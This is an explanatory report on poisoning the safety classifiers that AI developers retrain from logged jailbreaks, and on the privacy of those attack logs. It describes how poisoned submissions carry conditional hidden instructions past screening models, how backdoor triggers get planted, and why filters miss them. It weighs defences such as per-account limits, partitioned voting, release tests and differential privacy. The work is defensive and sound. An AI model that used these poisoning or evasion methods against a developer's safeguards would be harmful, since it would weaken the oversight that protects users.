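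Suppose one attack in 20 reaches the training process and the developer bans each account after ten attacks. An attacker would then need about 360 attacks and 36 accounts to get 18 attacks through, the number that Huang and colleagues used. The harder part would be making the attacks different enough that the developer didn't connect them.

Poisoning makes more sense for attackers who can wait and want a lasting effect. For example, a government might want a reliable way past a classifier, or a company might want a chatbot to stop discussing a competitor. Saboteurs like those behind Poison Fountain don't need to know which of their samples worked.

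### Why a lack of reports proves little

Microsoft noticed the 2013 attack because its software suddenly blocked programs that many people used. A narrower attack would be much harder to recognise. When Microsoft later searched three months of data for signs that someone had used its antivirus software as a weapon, it found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. According to Entrepreneur, security executives told Reuters that the damage from such attacks is hard to assess because false positives have many causes.

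AI developers face the same difficulty. If a chatbot started refusing questions about one hotel chain, staff might assume that its safety training had gone slightly wrong, which often happens without an attacker. A failure caused by a backdoor might look like any other missed attack.

Outsiders have little chance of finding the cause because companies don't publish the attack logs they train on. A company that discovered poisoning might also keep it quiet to avoid embarrassing itself or showing other attackers what works. Microsoft did publish its findings, but it needed other antivirus companies to help stop the crafted files from spreading.

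The lack of reported attacks is more reassuring if a successful attack would be likely to become public. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an attacker has poisoned a major developer's safety training should lower that estimate only to about 47% if one such attack in ten would become public, but to about 9% if nine in ten would. Nobody knows the real figure, but Microsoft's inconclusive search suggests that many attacks could go unreported because even the victim can't identify them.

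## Checks that limit an attacker's influence on training

Developers may never notice a poisoning attack, so they have to limit the damage in advance. They can apply checks when a submission arrives, before a language model generates variants of it, while the classifier trains, and before the new version goes live. Most of these checks come from spam filtering and image recognition, and researchers have tried only a few of them on methods like rapid response.

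### Limits on each contributor

The simplest check, which Bursztein recommends, is to make sure that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply a large share of the training data. This doesn't require recognising poisoned examples. A developer can cap the number of examples from each account, or give each further example less weight. If an account's second example counts for a half, its third for a third and so on, 18 examples from one account count for about 3.5. Unlike a strict cap, this weighting lets an honest tester who submits many examples keep contributing.

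Proliferation can turn each submission into as many as 1,000 training examples, so a limit on submissions has to cover their variants too. This weakens protection somewhat, because a classifier learns less about a rare jailbreak from fewer variants. Limits also affect the best contributors the most. A strict cap would have discarded much of the work of the four people who beat every question in Anthropic's public challenge.

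An attacker can get around the limits by opening more accounts, as spammers do. A joint limit on accounts that share an internet address or payment card makes this more expensive. Forum posts aren't tied to customer accounts, so a developer might treat a whole forum as one contributor.

The developer has to know where each training example came from to enforce any of these limits. For each generated example, the pipeline can store the submission it was based on, the account that sent the submission, and the model that wrote the example. If a reviewer finds a bad example, staff can remove the others generated from the same submission and check whatever else the account sent. These records need little storage, but privacy rules may limit how long a developer can link a text to an account.

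These records can miss indirect influence. Suppose an old classifier labels new prompts used to train the next one. An attacker who corrupted the old classifier has then influenced the labels on texts that other people wrote, and the records would show only those people's names.

Tracing sources is harder for text from the open web. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sites and giving anonymous pages less weight, but note that the poison in their attack made up a very small share of the text. They consider it more practical to monitor the agent's actions after training, for instance before it runs a downloaded program.

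### Screening before proliferation

A developer would naturally test whether a submitted jailbreak works before training on it. Huang and colleagues designed their poisoned submissions to pass this test by making the hidden instructions conditional. They instructed the model to carry on with the original jailbreak when it was simply answering the prompt, and to write the attacker's harmless question only if the surrounding text included a request for variations or similar examples, as a proliferation prompt must.

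One defence is to have another model look for such instructions first. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this role on 300 clean jailbreaks and on 18 poisoned ones for each of seven kinds of attack. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate was 18.5% for attacks that planted multiple-choice questions and 24.1% for those that planted programming tasks.

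At the average miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 past the screen, or about 75 using the programming attack. The rejected submissions would also alert the developer to a possible attack. The false alarms are tolerable, since the screen would wrongly flag only about 34 of 900 genuine jailbreaks (3.8%).

The researchers tried to cut the hidden instructions out of flagged submissions and keep the jailbreak, but in 35% of the correctly flagged cases this removed everything, and in 56% it left parts of the injection behind. Discarding every flagged submission would be simpler than sending them to a person, but less safe, because an attacker could then keep a new jailbreak out of the training data by adding an obvious injection to it.

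The other defence Huang and colleagues tested was Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant proliferation model. It cut the false positive rate on legal questions from 98% to 0%, but they tested it only against the attack on professional law.

Developers should probably expect worse results from both defences in practice. Huang and colleagues warn that they wrote their injections by hand and didn't adapt them to either defence. They also cite other researchers' adaptive attacks, which have beaten Meta SecAlign and various detectors. Neither defence would work against an attacker who uses no hidden instructions and relies on extra details in a real jailbreak.

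A developer can also filter the variants after the proliferation model generates them, since harmless questions should stand out among supposed jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues mention such a filter but did not test it, and they worry that it might reject the unusual variants that make proliferation useful. The existing safety classifier would be a poor filter because it would discard the jailbreaks it had failed to recognise.

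The proliferation model writes each variant for a particular harmful request, which the pipeline already has, so a better check might use a second model to look for that request in the variant. This check could reject a legal exam question, however the attacker had planted it, without rejecting a jailbreak that mentions a lighthouse, because the jailbreak would still contain the request.

### Looking for poison in the training set

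After combining the variants with the harmless examples, a developer can search the whole set for anything out of place. Recent results for language models are mostly discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge on poisoned data like the data a company might collect from many contributors. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

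In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender far more help than a real one would get. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, but other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

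No filter in the researchers' main tests found more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when a language model acting as judge had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked. When they removed a random tenth of the data and trained GPT-4.1 on the rest, it named Catholicism in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourites. When they used the informed judge to filter the data instead, the figure was 66%. Having another model paraphrase every answer in the training data lowered the figure only to 44%.

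However, this attacker had much more control than someone who submits jailbreaks. The attacker wrote the answers and, in most experiments, poisoned every example in the dataset. The attack also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, while the secret triggers that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number. Limiting each contributor's share of the training data might therefore stop an attack that no filter can detect.

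Filters can also do well against one attack and badly against another. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested filters on 19 sets of poisoned data for models that learn from captioned pictures. Three older filters found on average 47%, 37% and 7% of the poisoned examples. The paper's own filter found at least 90% in every set.

#### Rejecting examples that do damage

Another approach measures how an example affects the classifier, regardless of what the example looks like. Nelson and colleagues proposed this for SpamBayes and called it "reject on negative impact". For each new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from an existing pool. They trained one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compared the two filters' mistakes on the test emails. They did this five times and averaged the results. If the new email made the filter much worse,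 they left it out of training.

This works only if each training sample contains very few emails, because one bad email can do visible damage in a set of 21 but its effect would be too small to notice in a set of 10,000.

In the researchers' test, each dictionary-attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam emails caused more than 4.4, so a cut-off between the two values separated the groups perfectly. The method failed against targeted attacks because those emails only worsened the filter's judgement of a future message, which wasn't in the test sample.

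The same weakness would matter for a safety classifier. If the trusted examples included none about law, the test would miss the harm done by sixty poisoned legal questions. The method would also take a lot of compute, because testing 3,000 variants five times each would require 15,000 training runs. One legal question might also have too little effect on a large model to detect. Testing all the variants from one account together would take less compute and would probably be more sensitive.

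*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a more recent method for models that summarise text. It estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model, then checks how the most influential ones affect the model's behaviour. To avoid retraining from scratch, it trains the model in the opposite direction on the suspect examples. The method assumes that poisoned examples have an unusually large influence. This is reasonable when a few of them have to change a model, but it may not hold for an attack like *Phantom Transfer*, in which thousands of examples could each contribute a little.

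### Separately trained models that vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a limit on what an attacker can do, whatever the poisoned samples contain. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

Suppose 50 models classify a prompt, 40 as harmless and 10 as harmful. In the worst case, each poisoned sample switches one vote from harmless to harmful, so 15 samples would produce a tie at 25 votes each. The overall result therefore stays harmless with up to 15 poisoned samples if ties count as harmless, but only up to 14 if ties count as harmful.

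In general, if the leading answer has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, the number of poisoned samples that cannot change the result is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the leading answer and 1 if it goes to the other. The brackets mean rounding down. With a 40 to 10 vote, this gives 15 or 14.

The developer doesn't have to start with clean data. If at most $r$ of the samples came from an attacker, removing them all would not change the verdict, though the verdict may still be wrong for other reasons. The guarantee also varies by prompt, and when the vote is 26 to 24, it covers at most one poisoned sample.

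The proof requires that adding a sample changes only one part. Levine and Feizi therefore assigned each sample to a part using only its content, and made training repeatable by fixing the sample order and random choices. Changing an existing sample counts as two changes because the old and new versions may be assigned to different parts. A user who submits jailbreaks can usually only add samples, which count as one change each.

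*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models if they were trained on clean data.

#### Dividing the data by source

Proliferation breaks this guarantee if the developer assigns each variant to a part separately. If 1,000 variants of a single jailbreak were spread across 50 parts, each part would get about 20, and one hostile submission could change every vote. Even with three or four variants per jailbreak, as in Huang and colleagues' pipeline, four submissions could reach 16 parts, enough to reverse a 40 to 10 vote.

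The developer therefore has to put all variants of a submission in the same part. The vote then tolerates 15 hostile submissions, however many variants each has. Putting everything from one account in the same part is better still, because the vote then tolerates 15 hostile accounts.

Federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together, offers a precedent. *FLCert* (2022) divides users into groups by user ID, trains a model for each group and takes a majority vote. Users can't change their IDs after registering, so they can't choose their group. But *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) points out that an attacker can create fake users. Each one may land in a different group, so someone with 36 accounts could exceed a limit of 15.

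The proliferation step would also need to change. Huang and colleagues' pipeline wrote a fixed total number of variants, so an extra submission would affect how often it used the others, which might slightly change every part. To keep the guarantee, a developer would have to write the same number of variants for every submission and process each submission separately.

#### What voting costs

With more parts, an attacker has to corrupt more models, but each model has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on image classifiers. The last column of the table shows how many training pictures an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test pictures still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

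| Type of picture | Parts | Classified correctly | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

For the harder pictures, using more parts made the classifier less accurate and easier to poison, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

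Voting poses a more basic problem for rapid response because it limits the influence of a single helpful user as well as a hostile one. An honest report of a new jailbreak reaches only one part, so only one model learns from it. If the other 49 models still miss the jailbreak, they outvote that model, and the classifier misses it too.

Trusted data partly solves this problem, because a developer can give it to every model without weakening the guarantee. Levine and Feizi did something similar for attackers who can change labels but not photographs. Each model learned from all the photographs but used only its own part's labels. With 50 parts, this version classified 91% of the small photographs correctly, though it also used a different training method. For a new jailbreak, staff could figure out how it works, write new examples and give those to all 50 models. This would take time, and copying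 the attacker's wording would bring back some of the risk.

Voting is slower with language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a task. Each copy was trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the group's vote.

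The group chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. One request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because a single graphics processor ran the 500 copies one after another. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

A chat model is harder to protect than a classifier because each word affects the ones that follow. When Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences, basic voting could guarantee for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model, that nine changes to the data would not alter the first word (or piece of a word) of the answer.

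Voting may still help when attackers poison more data than the guarantee covers. In another test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers with 20 models. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the group. Voting helped in every comparison they made. That may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

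### Tests before release

If poisoned examples get through, the developer can still catch their effects before release. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must judge correctly before launch. It should never include outsiders' submissions. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the examples used to decide when to stop training included poisoned jailbreaks.

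A test of the overall false positive rate can miss a narrow attack. If 0.4% of conversations are about law and the classifier flags all of them, that rate rises by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is within the half-point rise that Anthropic allowed for its classifiers on WildChat. The developer therefore also needs separate tests for harmless subjects that an attacker might choose, such as professions, companies, political groups and school subjects, and for formats such as multiple choice.

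These tests don't need many questions per subject. High-school biology was the least affected of the five subjects that Huang and colleagues targeted, and the poisoned classifier flagged 47% of its questions. If each of ten questions independently had that chance of being flagged, the chance of all ten passing would be about 1 in 570. A developer who can run 10,000 test prompts would probably do better to test 1,000 subjects with ten prompts each than ten subjects with 1,000 prompts each.

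No list will include every hotel chain, so the developer should also compare the old and new classifiers on the same traffic. Bursztein suggests a "dark launch", in which the new classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything. Suppose the old classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations and the new one flags 10,600. The total has hardly changed, but if 400 of the newly flagged conversations are about employment law, the developer could find the problem by grouping the conversations on which the classifiers disagree by subject. Because both classifiers run on the same conversations, the developer wouldn't mistake the effect of a sudden burst of news about nuclear weapons for a change in the classifier.

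A dark launch takes time and extra computing. Developers in a hurry can instead run both classifiers on stored conversations, if their retention rules allow it. Either comparison can miss a change in how the classifier handles a subject that almost nobody asks about. An attacker might also spread the damage over several updates so that each change looks small. Comparing each new classifier with both the previous one and one from several months earlier would make this harder.

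A large shift can also occur because the new classifier flags attacks that the old one missed, as it is supposed to, so someone has to read samples of what it newly flags and what it newly allows. Adjusting the threshold automatically is a poor substitute for this review. When Nelson and colleagues reset SpamBayes' thresholds after a dictionary attack, the filter stopped marking legitimate emails as spam. But it put almost all spam in the "unsure" category, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set.

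#### Going back to the old classifier

Some damage will appear only after release. Bursztein advises preparing ways to delay or stop automated processing, deciding in advance whom to call, and testing the plan. Speed matters because a bad update can spread widely within hours, as Microsoft's antivirus mistake did in 2013.

Restoring the previous classifier also allows the jailbreak that prompted the update to work again, so a developer may have to spend a day either blocking lawyers' questions or allowing the jailbreak. The developer might keep the new classifier for the most dangerous subjects and restore the old one for all others.

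The developer has to remove the poisoned examples as well, or the next round of training will cause the same problem. If staff recorded each example's source, they can remove suspicious submissions and all their variants, then retrain. Otherwise, they may have to discard everything they collected since the last good version.

### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

A backdoor can leave ordinary test results unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learned to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggested the wrong city. After a secret phrase, it agreed with the user's mistake. Its accuracy on questions without the phrase stayed at about 88%, the same as before poisoning.

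To check a safety classifier for a backdoor, a developer can add many harmless phrases and themes to known attacks and see whether any of them gets the attacks past the classifier. This may be easier than guessing a password, because the added text may not have to match the attacker's trigger exactly. In one of Huang and colleagues' attacks, the classifier learned to classify requests as safe if they mentioned an image generator called Midjourney, but a similar sentence about another AI tool worked just as well. A test with roughly the right theme could have exposed the backdoor.

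Automated scanners search for triggers in the finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of raising no false alarms.

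The scanner works mainly on triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the trigger.

Questioning a model directly has similar limits. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their favourite things, a language-model judge flagged something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method worked much less well when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

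A developer can also train the model further on clean data to try to erase a backdoor it hasn't found. Fendley and colleagues report that this completely removed one backdoor, triggered by headlines about future events, but doesn't work against every attack.

### Combinations nobody has tested

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning into those used before, during and after training. A careful developer would use some of each. Draganov and colleagues call for combining records of where data came from with checks on the dataset and the finished model, but researchers usually test one defence at a time.

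*SafeTune* (2026) is a partial exception. It protects models that write code for designing computer chips. A filter removes suspicious training examples, and another model paraphrases users' prompts so that any remaining triggers are less likely to work. The filter looks for patterns in the structure of the chip designs, so it can't be applied directly to jailbreaks.

Huang and colleagues ran their screening model and their injection-resistant model separately. No published experiment appears to have combined the two, or to have used either one alongside contribution limits, rejection on negative impact, voting or subject-by-subject release tests in a rapid response pipeline.

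The separate failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are unrelated. If a screen misses one poisoned submission in ten and the proliferation model follows one hidden instruction in ten, multiplying gives an attack success rate of one in 100. The true rate may well be higher, because an injection subtle enough to fool one language model may also fool the next.

Some defences could also interfere with each other. Screening might discard an unusual new jailbreak, a cap might limit how many variants of it enter training, and the remaining models might then outvote any that learned to detect it. A test of the combined system would have to count both the new jailbreaks the classifier still learns to stop and the poisoned submissions it resists. The attacker in that test should know about every check and have several rounds of retraining to adapt.

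## Personal data in attack logs

Contribution limits and source records work only if the developer keeps track of who sent each example. This requires storing personal data, including data about the many people in an attack log who never attempted an attack.

### Who is in the log

A log usually holds much more than the sentence that triggered a flag. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use the entire conversation from a consumer's chat or coding session, including any content in it. This excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied their contents into the chat.

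Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a painkiller would be fatal, and gives a patient's age, weight and diagnosis. If a classifier flags the question, the attack log will contain health details about someone who may never have used the chatbot. Similarly, a programmer who asks how to break into a login page in order to fix it may leave an employer's code in the log.

Logs of real attacks also contain other people's data. A phishing email may name the employee it targets. Anthropic has disrupted operations that included systems for tracking dissidents, and the logs could well contain the dissidents' names. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The victims of such attacks never accepted the chatbot's terms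 and have no account setting to control how their data is used.

### Why most flags may be false

Some kinds of misuse are extremely rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analyzed broke the company's election rules.

Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that break a rule, $t$ the share of those that a classifier catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of its flags that are genuine is

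$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

At Anthropic's rate, 10 million conversations would include 200 that break the election rules. A classifier that catches 90% of them would flag 180. The table shows how many innocent conversations it would also flag.

| False positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1.8% |
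| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 64% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the rate in Anthropic's self-assessment, the log would contain more than 500 innocent conversations for every genuine attack attempt.

This is an extreme example because it counts only election misuse, which is rarer than all kinds of misuse combined. The rate is also imprecise, since 0.002% of 250,000 conversations is only five. A slower second check would remove many of the false flags, though probably fewer than its usual error rate suggests, because a conversation wrongly flagged by one classifier is more likely than others to be wrongly flagged by another.

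Nurses, crime novelists and security researchers probably make up a large share of the people logged by mistake, because they ask more questions that resemble attacks than most people do.

A false flag can also reduce a user's privacy further, because somebody flagged by mistake might have to give biometric data to Persona, the identity-checking company that Anthropic uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to restrict or suspend an account if it suspects a violation. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that some users who want to appeal may have to provide a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic says this affects only a small subset of users, whose accounts it has flagged but not banned.

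### How long flagged conversations last

Anthropic explains how long it stores consumers' data in *How long do you store my data?* and businesses' data in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The time limits for ordinary conversations differ between consumers and businesses, but those for flagged conversations are the same.

| | Consumer plans | Business API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
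| Conversation flagged as a violation | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classification scores for a flagged conversation | Up to 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| Conversation the user rated | 5 years | 5 years |

An automated flag is enough to start the longer retention periods, so Anthropic could keep the record of a mistaken flag for five years after deleting the text that would show the mistake.

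### What an opt-out covers

Anthropic's opt-out doesn't cover flagged chats, which the company may still use to train models for its Safeguards team.

Anthropic's privacy policy is worded more broadly and could cover more than classifiers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, quotes a clause under which Anthropic "will use" flagged chats to improve models for purposes that include AI safety research, even if the user has opted out. An older version of the *Privacy Policy* explicitly named both Anthropic's safety classifiers and its "internal generative models".

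Harmful examples can come from any user, but harmless ones come mainly from users who agree to share their chats. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms, it told users that sharing would make its detection systems less likely to flag harmless conversations (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). If nurses and lawyers tend to refuse because their work is confidential, the classifier will learn from too few harmless conversations about medicine and law, and will keep flagging such conversations.

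OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says that users can also opt out of training. But BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* notes that the company still uses automated tools and human reviewers to check conversations for misuse. Monitoring a chat is different from training on it, and whether the opt-out covers safety classifiers is less clear than in Anthropic's case.

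Business customers get stronger promises. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI makes a similar promise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). An attacker who wants to poison a classifier therefore probably has a better chance with a consumer account.

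### Monitoring text that staff can't read

Even when a business has a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models, for reasons it gave in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. A classifier that reads each message separately and then discards it can't detect the pattern. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

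Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Both developers have since offered designs in which software compares conversations that the developer's staff can't read.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps a customer's text on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who appeals can choose to share the text. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for people to review because the law requires it to report such material.

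Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. When its monitoring finds a possible threat in the customer's cloud storage, it creates a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or answers. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations, and that the data isn't used to train models or classifiers. An attack through one of these accounts therefore can't poison the next classifier.

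These designs also change who investigates. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer's own security team, which works well if a thief has stolen an employee's credentials but badly if the customer is the attacker. The business customer whose account produced more than 100,000 serious child abuse violations might not have reported itself. OpenAI can use its alerts to decide whether to act against a customer. This gives some protection against such customers, although OpenAI's staff would have to decide without seeing the text.

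### What a trained model can reveal

Deleting a conversation from the log doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages from the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The passages included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which had appeared in only one document. Two years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and other researchers got ChatGPT to produce text from its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

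The news article that DFRLab got Llama 3.1 to reproduce appeared at least 17 times in a web archive. Models generally memorise repeated text more easily, so proliferation could make a leak more likely. If the nurse's question becomes 1,000 variants and each keeps the patient's details, the model trains on those details 1,000 times.

Refusal training carries less risk if engineers train the model to write only the refusal, because the model then doesn't practise writing the user's words, though it may still learn some of them.

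A classifier that outputs only a score can't reproduce a conversation from its training data. But someone who already has a text may be able to tell whether it was in the training set, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. This is called membership inference. It can reveal sensitive information even to someone who already has the text, because it shows that the text was in an attack log.

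The snooper might not need the text. They could send the classifier the same harmless question with many different names and see whether one name raises the score. Huang and colleagues' results suggest this could work, since product names in real jailbreaks caused some false alarms even without hidden instructions. But they didn't test people's names, and their attacker supplied about 1% of the training set, far more than most people in a log would.

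An ordinary user sees only whether the system blocked a message, so this test would take many attempts, which the developer might notice. The protection is weaker if someone steals the classifier. Many classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so the thief could try to make the model write text.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data. Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

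$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, training gives almost the same range of results with or without that person, so nobody can learn much about them from the model. The term $\delta$ allows a small chance of a larger difference, and is zero in the examples below. Engineers usually meet the definition by limiting how much each person's examples can change the model at each training step, then adding random noise.

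Differential privacy makes rare attacks especially hard for a classifier to learn. Suppose a classifier that has never trained on a certain jailbreak has a 1% chance of catching it. With $\varepsilon=1$, one person's report can raise that chance to at most $e\times1\%$, or about 2.7%. Reports from $k$ people can raise it to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\times1\%$, so at least five people must report the jailbreak before the classifier can have a 95% chance of catching it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, at least 46 people must report it.

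Rapid response tries to learn as much as possible from one example, and differential privacy deliberately prevents that.

The same bound limits what a poisoner can do. If 18 accounts each send a hostile submission and $\varepsilon=0.1$, they can raise the chance that the classifier flags a particular legal question from 1% to at most 6%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. A developer who wants a guarantee against 18 hostile accounts would therefore have to wait for dozens of honest reports of each new jailbreak, or have staff write examples.

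These calculations treat all variants of a person's submissions as that person's data. If the developer protected each variant separately, 1,000 variants of the nurse's question would get almost no protection as a group. Third parties are harder to protect. If 50 accounts harass the same woman, limiting each account's influence may do little to hide her name.

### Training on less of the conversation

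Developers can also remove personal details before training. OpenAI has released a model called Privacy Filter that finds names, addresses and similar details in text. AiNews reports that OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version, and that the released version had an F1 score of 96% on a standard test. F1 combines the share of flagged details that are personal with the share of personal details that the filter finds. If both shares were 96%, the filter would miss 2,000 personal details in a log containing 50,000.

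Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since a rare diagnosis and the name of a hospital could identify the nurse's patient. Removing names can also prevent backdoors that are triggered by a particular name. Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer in German when a prompt mentioned Michael, and it couldn't have learned this if a filter had replaced every name with the same placeholder. A poisoner could get around the filter by choosing a trigger that isn't a name, such as a lighthouse.

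Rewriting the logged attacks protects personal data further. If a developer extracts only the style of a jailbreak, as Sangfor does, the user's original request, including any details about a patient, doesn't need to enter the training set. The developer still has to check that the description of the style doesn't quote the user.

Anthropic's Clio shows staff even less of users' conversations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse*, it removes personal details, groups similar conversations and gives each group a summary and a title, such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". Staff could write training examples from such a title without reading anybody's chat. Anthropic said that Clio found misuse its other methods had missed. But a jailbreak that only one person has used might not form a group, so Clio is better suited to common misuse than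 to the new attacks that rapid response is meant for.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but a developer can hardly rely on it to train on flagged chats after the user has opted out. The obvious alternative is "legitimate interests", which the older version of Anthropic's policy listed as a basis for detecting and preventing misuse.

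In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, gave improving threat detection as an example of an interest that may be legitimate. A developer must also show that it needs the personal data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. If synthetic rewrites train a classifier equally well, the developer may struggle to show that it needs the nurse's real conversation.

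The GDPR generally forbids using health details unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone aren't enough, and the nurse can't simply consent for the patient.

The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A developer that stores a conversation to check for misuse can probably argue that training a misuse classifier is a closely related purpose. That argument is weaker if the developer trains a general chat model on the conversation, so the broad wording of Anthropic's policy may be harder to defend than a promise to use the data only to train safety classifiers.

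People can ask a company to erase their data, with some exceptions. Anthropic says that when a consumer deletes a chat, it won't be used in future training, but the data remains in models already trained. Whether the law requires more depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify a person from it or extract their data through queries. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and if the training was unlawful, they may be able to order the company to delete the model.

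A classifier that outputs only a score should pass this test more easily than a chat model. If it fails, the developer can remove the conversation and retrain the classifier, which takes Anthropic under an hour. Retraining a large chat model from scratch could take months. In either case, the developer has to know which training examples came from the person who wants their data erased.

### When removing names hides an attacker

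According to its training-data page, Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects people who rate a conversation about their health. But the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' paper cast 200 votes, which could look like the opinions of 200 people if a developer removed the IDs before counting.

According to ConductAtlas, the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 lets Anthropic reconnect de-identified chats to a user to enforce its rules, so flagged conversations are less anonymous. The GDPR still treats these de-identified chats as personal data because the company can work out whose they are. Being able to look up a user does little against poisoning by itself, since staff would first have to suspect a particular example. Catching 18 crafted submissions requires routine checks for whether many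 examples share a source.

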